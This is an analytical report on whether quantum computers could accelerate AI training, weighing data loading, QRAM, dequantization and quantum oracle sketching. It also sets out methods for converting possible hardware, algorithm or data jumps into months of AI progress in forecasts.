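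PennyLane, a quantum software project run by the Canadian company Xanadu, has estimated what a quadratic speed-up would do for GPT-4. It used rumoured figures of 1.76 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, for which the usual rule gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The square root of that is 1.2 × 10¹³ steps. At a billion steps a second, training would take about three hours, compared with three months on 25,000 GPUs. (The rumoured figures give more than six times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, but using the lower estimate would only shorten the time to a little over an hour.)

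The figure of a billion steps a second comes from a physical limit on how fast a superconducting qubit can change. PennyLane acknowledges that real devices don't reach this speed, and the estimate ignores noise. With steps of 10 microseconds, the same run would take almost four years.

The table compares a quantum computer with the 100-megawatt site of Rubin chips described earlier, which would take about 83 days to complete a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

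| Length of a quantum step | Time for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with a quadratic speed-up | Smallest run on which the quantum computer wins | Time that run would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond (PennyLane's ideal) | 18 hours | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 minutes |
| 1 microsecond | 2 years | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 18 years |
| 10 microseconds | 20 years | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1,800 years |

These figures overstate the quantum computer's performance because they count a whole multiplication or addition as one step, when it would take many logical operations. Adding more quantum computers wouldn't help much either. Doubling the number of classical chips can roughly halve the time for a training run, but splitting a Grover search between two quantum computers makes it only 1.4 times faster.

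PennyLane also calculated that quantum training would become cheaper than classical training at 100 trillion parameters, but its inputs imply a much higher figure. IBM's machines could run about 1,500 layers of operations per second, at $1.60 per second, or about a tenth of a cent per layer. At that price, 1.2 × 10¹³ layers would cost about $12 billion, over 100 times the $100 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost. Because the quantum advantage grows only with the square root of the run's size, the run would have to be over 10,000 times larger to break even, which means more than 10 quadrillion parameters if the amount of text stayed the same.

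The most doubtful part of the estimate is the quadratic speed-up, which PennyLane assumed. Grover's algorithm searches a set of possible answers, but training calculates a gradient, changes the weights slightly, and repeats from the new weights. There is no known general way to replace N of training's arithmetic operations with √N quantum ones.

### Getting data in and results out

Many of the fastest quantum algorithms assume that the computer can look up every record in a dataset at once, in superposition. Real data sit in ordinary memory and must first be loaded into superposition, which is known as the data loading problem. Loading N items generally takes at least N operations. At 10 microseconds per operation, one pass through the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take about ten years. Measurement then destroys the state, so the data must be loaded again for the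 next run.

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would let a quantum computer look up all the entries in a dataset quickly. In principle, a developer could build it once for a dataset and use it many times. But *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best known error-corrected design needs resources that grow in proportion to the data, which can cancel out the advantage.

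The boldest claim about training depends on QRAM. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), an essay in *Dædalus*, describes a quantum algorithm for training certain wide and deep neural networks. Classical training on n examples takes effort proportional to t × n², where t is the number of passes through the data, because developers usually increase the number of weights with the number of examples. The quantum algorithm's effort would scale as n + t × log(n). For a trillion examples and one pass, that is about a trillion steps instead of a trillion trillion.

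Spiropulu and Neven say that nobody knows how to build error-corrected QRAM with fast enough lookups at a reasonable cost. The algorithm also replaces training with solving a set of linear equations, which works because a sufficiently wide network barely changes its internal features during training. Large language models owe much of their ability to features that do change, so they might not get a similar speed-up even if such QRAM existed.

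PennyLane describes another loading problem, which affects quantum versions of the Transformer. A language model represents each token as a list of about 10,000 numbers, and most proposed designs need at least one error-corrected qubit for each number. If the number of these qubits started at one and doubled every 18 months, it would reach 10,000 in about 20 years. The amplitudes of only 14 qubits can store the same list, but PennyLane says current methods for doing this are much less accurate than leading models require.

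Getting results out of a quantum computer is hard too. Under Holevo's theorem, proved in 1973, measuring n qubits can reliably yield at most about n bits of information, however many amplitudes they have. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 6.4 trillion bits even in 4-bit form. A machine with 1,000 logical qubits would need at least 6.4 billion runs to output them all, which would take about 200 years at one run a second. Quantum computers are therefore better suited to problems with short answers, such as the two factors of a large number.

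### Trainable quantum circuits

Another approach is to train the quantum circuit itself. Its operations have adjustable settings, such as how far each one rotates a qubit. The quantum computer runs the circuit, and a classical computer changes the settings to reduce the error, much as it would adjust a neural network's weights.

In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues found that gradients practically vanish in large circuits of this kind when the settings start at random values. Changing any one setting then has almost no effect on the result. For typical deep circuits, the average squared gradient roughly halves with each added qubit. Smaller gradients take more runs to measure, so the number of runs roughly doubles with each qubit. At 60 qubits, measuring a single gradient would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30 million years at a thousand runs a second.

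Researchers can avoid vanishing gradients by using shallow or specially structured circuits. But in 2023, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that the structure that keeps the gradients large often makes the circuit easy for a classical computer to simulate. Even without vanishing gradients, training would take many circuit runs, because a quantum circuit usually needs separate runs to get the gradient for each setting, while a neural network gets the gradient for every weight from one backward pass.

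Quantum methods have so far performed poorly on ordinary data. PostQuantum's *Quantum Machine Learning in 2026*, a review by the founder of a quantum consulting firm, describes a 2025 comparison by Sheoran and colleagues on five datasets. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classical methods, did best on three, and a quantum method did best on only one. The trainable quantum circuit scored below 50% on both tasks with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

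HSBC and IBM reported a more promising result in September 2025. Adding features generated by a quantum computer improved predictions about bond trading by up to 34%. The improvement appeared on noisy hardware but disappeared in a noiseless simulation. PostQuantum notes that the team didn't rule out that classical random features could give the same benefit.

### Speed-ups that classical methods matched

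Much of the excitement about quantum machine learning goes back to 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations. For some systems with N unknowns, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of N, while classical methods need at least N steps to write the answer down. The quantum algorithm avoids those N steps by producing a quantum state whose amplitudes encode the solution, but the user can measure only a few overall properties of the solution from that state.

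Because much of machine learning consists of linear algebra, the algorithm inspired hundreds of others, many with claimed exponential speed-ups. One, from 2016, recommended products to customers based on what similar customers liked. In 2018, Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that did nearly as well. Scott Aaronson's *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* recounts that Tang was 18 and had just finished her bachelor's degree at the University of Texas, where Aaronson taught her.

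A small example shows how a classical computer can compete. Suppose we want the inner product of two lists, x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A quantum computer can estimate it by loading both lists as amplitudes and measuring their overlap. A classical computer can estimate it by picking a position at random, with probability equal to the square of x's value there, and dividing y's value at that position by x's. It gets 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 in 36% of cases and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in 64%, for an average of 0.96.

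The number of picks depends on how precise the answer must be, not on how long the lists are. About 10,000 picks give an answer to within roughly 0.01, even for lists with a trillion entries. The computer needs the data in a form that lets it pick entries with the right probabilities, but the quantum recommendation algorithm needed the same arrangement, so the comparison is fair. Much of the quantum algorithm's apparent speed-up came from this data structure.

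Tang later applied similar methods to quantum algorithms for clustering and for principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a dataset. *A setback for quantum machine learning* (dleykam, 2021) explains that the quantum versions keep only a polynomial speed-up, which error correction would probably cancel out. Aaronson (2022) was also sceptical of widely repeated claims about exponential speed-ups for practical machine learning.

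The classical methods have not eliminated the advantage of the 2009 algorithm itself. Huang and colleagues note that this advantage is real if quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones at all, as most experts believe. The classical methods work best when a few patterns explain most of the data, as with customers' tastes, but this is often not the case for equations from physics.

### Streaming data through a small quantum computer

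*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proposes quantum oracle sketching, a way to load data without QRAM. An oracle is an operation that looks up data in superposition, and the method builds an approximate one from a stream of ordinary samples.

Suppose a table gives a yes or no for each of N items, and the quantum computer needs to flip the sign of the amplitude of every item marked yes. M samples from the table arrive in random order. Each time a marked item appears, the computer rotates that item's amplitude by a small angle, 180° × N/M, and then discards the sample. Every item appears about M/N times, so the rotations for a marked item add up to about 180°, and a 180° rotation flips the sign.

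With 4 items and 400 samples, for example, each rotation is 1.8°. A marked item that appears exactly 100 times gets a rotation of 180°. If it appears 105 times, it gets 189°, which is 9° too much. More samples make the frequencies more even, and the average error falls in proportion to N/M. Randomly chosen rotations generally give a much larger error, proportional to N²/M. This method avoids that because each sample affects only its own item's amplitude, so errors on different items don't compound.

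That is enough for one query, or use of the oracle. An algorithm that makes Q queries has to build the oracle afresh each time, and each one must be Q times more accurate to keep the total error below ε. The number of samples is therefore roughly

M ≈ N × Q² / ε

With a million items and a permitted error of 1%, one query takes about 100 million samples and ten queries take about 10 billion, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues proved that for any method of this kind, the number of samples must grow with Q², the square of the number of queries. If the data contain repeats, the number of samples also grows in proportion to the repetition.

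A quantum computer can use less memory than a classical one to solve linear equations, sort items into two classes, and find the main pattern in a dataset. It never stores the data, so the number of qubits it needs grows only with a power of log(N). Zhao and colleagues proved that a classical machine given the same number of samples can't do these tasks with memory proportional to N^0.99, or to any smaller power of N.

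The proof constructs problems in which each useful fact is spread across two blocks of samples. To recover the fact, a classical machine has to carry information from one block to the next, and its memory limits how much it can carry. If a problem takes Q_C classical queries but only Q quantum ones, a classical machine using as many samples as the quantum computer needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. For a problem that takes a billion classical queries and ten quantum ones, that is about 10 million bits.

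The proof holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time between samples and, unusually for this field, doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard. The hard cases are artificial, but the quantum method works on any dataset that meets certain conditions, such as having mostly zero entries. Zhao and colleagues also found a way to read out a compact classical model that can classify new examples, so Holevo's limit doesn't rule the method out.

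### What the memory saving is worth

Using four real datasets, including film reviews and measurements of gene activity in blood cells, Zhao and colleagues estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. They solved the problems classically and relied on their proof that the quantum method would converge to the same answers. They didn't run the quantum circuits, which would be too large to simulate.

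For classification, the number of qubits depends on the number of items, N, the number of features, D, and the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column, s:

qubits = 2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

with each logarithm rounded up. For 50,000 reviews, 100,000 different words and a word that appears in 20,000 reviews, this gives 36 + 15 + 4 = 55.

However, the classical memory in these tests was small, less than a phone has. Ten thousand times 60 is 600,000 numbers, which take up about 2.4 megabytes, and a million times 60 takes up about 240 megabytes. The saving would matter only for datasets far larger than the ones tested, and a quantum computer would take a very long time to read those.

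The first author's blog post, Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, says that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would also require datasets and processing times on the scale of the universe. Even a dataset only large enough to fill all the world's storage, about 16 zettabytes in 2025, would take about 500,000 years to read once at a billion bytes a second.

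The post's best practical example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour, faster than anyone can store them, and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But a quantum computer with 10-microsecond operations could take in at most 100,000 samples a second if it handled them one by one, and a petabyte an hour is about 280 billion bytes a second. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing many of the rotations in parallel, which would help but might need more qubits.

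They also acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data needs a comparable number of steps and may finish sooner, because its steps are faster. This is Amit Hagar's main criticism in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*. He calls the result a compression of memory, not a speed-up, for a machine that nobody has built. He still considers it a significant piece of theory, and other theorists are already building on it. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) applies the method to networks of connected points, and *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) studies a related setting where results can be requested at any moment.

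*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) is the most detailed independent check. Current quantum computers mostly run jobs prepared in advance and can't easily take in new data during a calculation. Markidis therefore collected the samples on a classical computer and turned them into a fixed circuit. This allows tests with today's tools but gives up the proven memory advantage, because a classical computer has to store the circuit.

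He tried the method on matching DNA sequences that had mutated from the same parent. In idealised simulations, 8,192 samples found the right family 99% of the time, although the dataset contained 16,288 short stretches of DNA. This is encouraging because it suggests a rough oracle can be good enough for a useful answer.

But the circuits were far too long. A smaller version with 1,024 samples and only nine qubits needed between 398,000 and 917,000 two-qubit operations, even after he combined repeated rotations. At one error per thousand operations, a single run would contain hundreds of errors. The newsletter article *Quantum advantage on classical data* adds that the method still has to beat the practical shortcuts classical programmers use, not just general-purpose methods with proven guarantees.

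The first author says the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for language models. The proofs cover linear methods, which draw a single boundary through the data, while a language model has many nonlinear layers. A few racks of chips can also hold everything training stores for V4-Pro's weights, so memory isn't the main obstacle to training.

The growth with Q² would also be a serious problem, because training is a long chain of updates that each need fresh access to the data. If a quantum version made one query for each of 100,000 updates, it would need 10 billion times as many samples as a single query. A practical method would have to avoid that chain, as the 2009 algorithm does for linear equations.

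### Quantum simulation as a source of training data

Quantum computers might contribute more to AI by producing data than by training models. Molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, and the computation needed to simulate them exactly on a classical computer grows exponentially with the number of electrons. A quantum computer can represent the electrons directly in its qubits. Loading data is also much less of a problem, because the input is a short description of the molecule.

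Chemists already train models to predict the forces between atoms, using examples that classical computers calculate with approximations. Spiropulu and Neven point out that these models can only be as accurate as their examples, and that the approximations are poor when electrons strongly affect one another, as they do in many metal compounds. A quantum computer could supply better examples, and a model trained on them would still run on ordinary chips.

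They suggest two other uses. Many proteins are hard to study when bound to a drug molecule or a cell membrane, which limits the data for systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes. Quantum computers could help interpret magnetic measurements of these proteins. Google and the University of California, Berkeley have demonstrated this method on small organic molecules. In fusion research, a simulation could show how fuel behaves just before it ignites. They estimate that one second of equivalent experimental data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

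Slow calculations would limit the size of these datasets. In 2021, Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that calculating one energy of FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that helps bacteria make fertiliser from air, would take about four days on a machine with 4 million physical qubits, or about 90 results a year. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset contains over 100 million approximate calculations. Better algorithms have since reduced the estimates, and smaller molecules would take less time, but quantum results will probably be scarce at first. They may be most useful for correcting a model that has already learned from millions of approximate calculations.

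The case for quantum computers is also strong when the data come from quantum systems. PostQuantum describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used entangled light to learn how an optical process behaves, with roughly 600 billion times fewer samples than a method without entanglement would need. This could be valuable for sensors and physics experiments, but like robot data, it would mainly improve specialised models. Nothing so far suggests that more accurate molecular energies would make a language model generally more capable.

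### Machines, roadmaps and forecasts

Existing quantum computers are small. Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, enough for one logical qubit. Google used it to show that errors fell as the error-correcting code grew, which matters because it means that adding qubits can improve reliability. In November 2025, Quantinuum reported 48 logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical ones, but a code that uses only about two physical qubits per logical qubit corrects too few errors for long calculations.

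In 2025, IBM published one of the more specific roadmaps, with a machine called Starling planned for 2029 and a larger one, Blue Jay, for 2033 or later. The table compares both machines with two of the calculations above. The figure for film reviews assumes 250,000 entries, ten queries and an error of 10%. It counts only one operation per sample, so the true number would be higher.

| Machine or task | Logical qubits | Operations |
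|---|---|---|
| IBM Starling (planned) | 200 | 100 million |
| IBM Blue Jay (planned) | 2,000 | 1 billion |
| Classifying film reviews by the streaming method | 55 | At least 250 million |
| Training GPT-4 with an assumed quadratic speed-up | At least 10,000 | 12 trillion |

IBM's Starling would have enough qubits for the film-review task but probably couldn't run for long enough to finish it. IBM's Blue Jay might be able to finish it, but an ordinary laptop already can. Training GPT-4 would take 12,000 times as many operations as IBM plans for Blue Jay, even with a speed-up that nobody knows how to achieve.

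The technology research firm Gartner (2026) predicted in August that no company would run AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. It also expects that through 2030, quantum computers will have too few logical qubits to run economically viable AI algorithms. Gartner warns that products sold as "quantum AI" usually run mostly or entirely on classical chips. PostQuantum lists a quantum language model among the things it would not fund.

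Spiropulu and Neven are much more optimistic. They predict that AI will merge with quantum computing well before AI is 100 years old, which by their count is about 25 years away. Neven leads Google's quantum computing work and co-wrote the streaming paper, so he has an interest in the outcome. Their forecast and Gartner's could both be right, because quantum computing could be useless for AI in 2030 and important in 2045.

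AI could also speed up the development of quantum hardware. Google's AlphaQubit, a Transformer that identifies errors from the results of error-correction checks, did better than the best methods designed by people. But larger and more reliable machines would still need an algorithm for training nonlinear networks. Spiropulu and Neven argue that researchers will find useful methods by trial and error once the machines are big enough, as they did with neural networks. This is plausible, but forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, and digital chips will keep improving in the meantime.

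## How to size a possible jump in a forecast

A forecaster can size a one-off gain by working out how long the existing trend would take to match it. A chip that is ten times better, for example, would give developers an increase in training compute that they would get before long anyway, because training compute already grows so fast.

### Months of trend

If an improvement multiplies an input by k, and the trend multiplies that input by g each year, then

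months of trend = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

Training compute for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth (12 × ln 10 / ln 5). A developer that got ten times the compute tomorrow would have the amount it had expected to have 17 months later. If its compute then kept growing at the same rate, it would stay about 17 months ahead of the original trend.

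Epoch AI also arrived at 17 months in early 2025, but the match is a coincidence. It calculated how long algorithmic progress would take to equal a tenfold increase in compute, assuming that this progress doubles efficiency every five months. Under Epoch AI's central estimate, that efficiency triples every year, it would take 25 months.

Ability improves through compute and methods together. Fivefold growth in one and threefold in the other make 15-fold growth a year in effective compute, so the same gain buys less time:

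| One-off gain in compute | Months of compute growth (5× a year) | Months of compute and methods together (15× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 | 3 |
| 3× | 8 | 5 |
| 10× | 17 | 10 |
| 100× | 34 | 20 |
| 1,000× | 52 | 31 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough check. Judging by the Llama 3 models, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 7 points to the index. Compute growth of 15-fold a year should then add about 8 points a year, which matches how fast the index rose before reasoning models arrived. The index now rises by 14 points a year, so a 7-point jump equals only six months of progress. The Llama results are so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from three to nine months.

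Hardware improves much more slowly than training compute grows. On AXRP, Sevilla said in 2024 that better chips, at a fixed level of precision, accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from spending more money. Performance per dollar has lately improved by about 49% a year, so a chip with ten times the performance per dollar would be nearly six years ahead of other chips, but it would put an AI developer only 17 months ahead on compute.

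These trends also include the gains from past surprises, such as shorter number formats and reasoning models, so adding every promising invention to the fivefold trend will count some gains twice.

### How adoption turns an invention into a slope

Suppose a new chip does ten times the work of a digital chip for the same price and power, and keeps that lead as digital chips improve. A company replaces its digital chips with the new ones over four years, slowly at first because the manufacturer is still learning to make them. The table leaves out ordinary growth.

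| End of year | New chips in the fleet | Computing power | Growth during the year | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.9× | 1.9× | 5 months |
| 2 | 40% | 4.6× | 2.4× | 11 months |
| 3 | 80% | 8.2× | 1.8× | 16 months |
| 4 | 100% | 10× | 1.2× | 17 months |

If ordinary growth continues at fivefold a year, the company's computing power grows about 12-fold in the second year and an average of about ninefold a year over the four years. Growth then returns to fivefold a year. Someone looking at the fleet's total would see a few years of steep growth, with no obvious date for the invention.

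Economists see the same pattern in productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Afterwards, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster.

Four years would be quick for a really new kind of hardware. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) points out that earlier technologies took decades or centuries to fully replace older ones, partly because people had to redesign whole systems around them. Lead times for new AI chips also add to the four years.

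But the largest training run could jump before the fleet does. At the end of the first year, the new chips make up a tenth of the fleet but can do as much work as the whole original fleet. If the company normally gives a fifth of its computing power to its largest run, putting all the new chips into one run would make that run five times bigger. A forecast of the best model's capability therefore depends on when a developer could fill one cluster with the new chips, which may be years before they make up most of the fleet.

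New training methods can spread even faster, because they run on chips that developers already own. Reasoning models went from a novelty to the industry standard within about a year.

### When something else runs short

A gain in one input helps less when another input is the limit. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030 if each constraint applied alone. Electricity would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip production about 9 × 10²⁹. On those figures, a chip that used no electricity at all would raise the limit only 4.5-fold, equal to 11 months of growth at the trend rate, before developers ran out of chips. Both estimates have ranges of more than tenfold, so chip production could easily be the tighter limit.

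Chip production has its own bottlenecks. Sevilla explained that Nvidia couldn't make enough H100s partly because there were too few machines for packaging, the stage that joins the processor to its memory. A better design that needed the same machines would have faced the same shortage.

The earlier calculations for text and analog hardware look much less dramatic when converted to months. With a fixed amount of text, the first tenfold increase in compute is worth about 14 months instead of 17, and the next is worth only 9. A 2.4-fold gain, the limit for analog training, is worth six or seven months.

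Slightly easing the shortage of the scarcest input can matter more than greatly increasing another input. If electricity is the limit, a chip that is twice as efficient doubles the largest possible training run, while ten times more private text might have almost no effect that year.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has searched for sudden progress in older technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes and explosives. The researchers looked for likely examples, collected historical records, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record was.

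In the researchers' illustration, a technology was at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. An invention has now taken it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years and "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

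| | Jumps found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, since one event can affect several trends. The events include nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but those jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

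These numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the team looked for trends that might contain jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes the sample as heavily skewed towards large jumps. The size of a jump can also depend on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fitted the earlier ships better.

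Neither of the study's two AI trends, image recognition up to 2012 and chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, jumped ahead by ten or more years' worth of progress. That isn't very reassuring, because ten years of progress is a huge amount in a fast-moving field. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, it would have to rise almost ten-million-fold overnight to count as a ten-year jump. A tenfold step would be far too small to count, so we can't use the study to estimate how likely one is.

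*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is more useful for its patterns than for its frequencies. It reports that trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. AI looks similar so far, with a very large jump on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, and steady progress on the broad index.

Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but the rate increased to 5.7 kelvin a year around the time a 90-kelvin material was discovered in 1987. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a good reason not to assume, as the fleet example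 does, that growth always returns to its old rate.

### Unused hardware and data

The adoption example assumes that somebody has to build the new hardware. In an overhang, by contrast, the hardware already exists and only the method is missing. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before.

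The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes an unusually strong version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence (ability far beyond people's in almost every field), but that a different learning algorithm could. His evidence is that the human brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in our genome, and people with that one design have invented everything from farming to rockets.

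He guesses that this algorithm could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming chip. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to try it, and the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies.

A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* adds that experiments on this scale have become cheap. A person's brain may do roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The commenter estimates that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost around $30,000 in 2030.

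One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method already. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare, but points out that useful ideas can be overlooked for a long time, as wheels on suitcases were. Another commenter observes that several alternatives to the Transformer match it without doing much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But the alternatives might share a limitation that a more radical design would avoid.

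A new method would probably work badly at first, and developers would start investing once it looked promising. That would spread some of the gain over time, though perhaps only over months.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for technologies that paused for outside reasons, such as a war or a ban, and then caught up quickly because their inputs had kept improving. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

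That search was about pauses, so it is only indirect evidence about new methods. Optical cables are a closer example. One generation of cable came late because it needed three technical changes at once, and progress was then unusually fast until cables caught up with the old trend.

AI may also have had an overhang. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, which let researchers scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models also started well behind the largest AI systems in compute and caught up around 2020. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, nearly twice as fast as the wider trend. In both cases, catching up took years and appeared as a steeper growth trend.

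That was partly because researchers had to be convinced that scaling worked. Today's developers already believe it does, and they have vastly more hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that using every available chip now wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms that needed far less.

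Unused data could cause a similar leap. If someone found a way to recover exact hand movements from ordinary video, developers could train robots on YouTube's estimated 35,000 years of footage. That is about 300 times the length of Nvidia's million-hour collection, although much of YouTube's footage shows nothing a robot needs to learn.

A thousandfold saving in compute would equal more than four years of compute growth, and it could happen without new factories. Converting the saving into years assumes that the new method improves with compute in the same way as the old one, but Byrnes expects it wouldn't. It is better to give his scenario its own probability than to add a large number of months to the trend.

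### How forecasters treat steps

Epoch AI mostly extrapolates. It recommends its compute trend as a starting point for forecasts, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. It studies some inputs separately, as in its estimates for 2030, but forecasters would have to adjust for a new kind of chip themselves.

Even a forecast that extends a steady trend can have a wide range. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have chosen a growth rate between about threefold and sevenfold a year. Projecting those rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest model. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁵, well inside the range. But the top of the range is 15 times the bottom, so a tenfold jump could have happened and still left the result within it.

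Daniel Kokotajlo made a better forecast by writing a story. The host of AXRP recalled that Kokotajlo predicted in about 2021 that the largest model of 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* and has since built a model with separate inputs for computing power, human researchers and AI researchers. In that model, automated research speeds up further research, so progress can accelerate without an outside shock. A better chip could easily be added as extra computing power, but it is less obvious how to include a new source of data.

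The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) for probabilities and dates. Panelists can allow for any surprise, but readers can't see how much the possibility of a new chip or method affected a forecast. The panels have also underestimated some jumps. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

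Median forecasts are particularly bad at showing unlikely steps. If there is a 10% chance of a tenfold gain within five years, the average forecast moves forward by about two months, while the median barely changes. A forecast is more informative if it lists the ordinary trend, the size of the possible step in months, and the probability of the step separately.

### Signs that a step is coming

Some jumps can be predicted by tracking a technology that starts far below the record but improves faster than the current leader. Grace gives the example of the intercontinental missile, which cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than plane speeds, but rockets couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could cross the ocean. A ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to travel that far, so anyone following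 rockets could have predicted the jump.

For new hardware, the equivalent measures are the size of the largest model trained on the physical device and its growth rate. Even if physical analog runs started at the size of the largest simulated one and grew 50-fold a year, ten times faster than the frontier, they would need more than eight years to close the gap. A physical run within a thousandfold of the frontier would be a much more urgent sign. For quantum computers, the sign to watch for is a practical algorithm for training nonlinear networks.

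Large orders would come later but would be more reliable. A chip can't fill a big cluster until someone has reserved factory space, packaging machines and electricity for it.

A better training method might show up first in small experiments. Byrnes notes that Transformers and the older LSTMs have different scaling curves. If a new method beats the Transformer by the same factor at several sizes, its advantage is probably a one-off gain that a forecaster can convert into months of progress. If the advantage keeps growing with size, it will be larger at scale than in small tests.

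For private data, the most useful sign would be a fair test showing that agents trained on real company archives perform better than agents trained on synthetic ones. For robots, it would be a model that learned precise movements from ordinary web video.

Public evidence will usually be late. Sevilla told AXRP that the models developers are training or testing internally may be two to four times larger than those they have released. At fivefold growth a year, that gap would put outsiders five to ten months behind.
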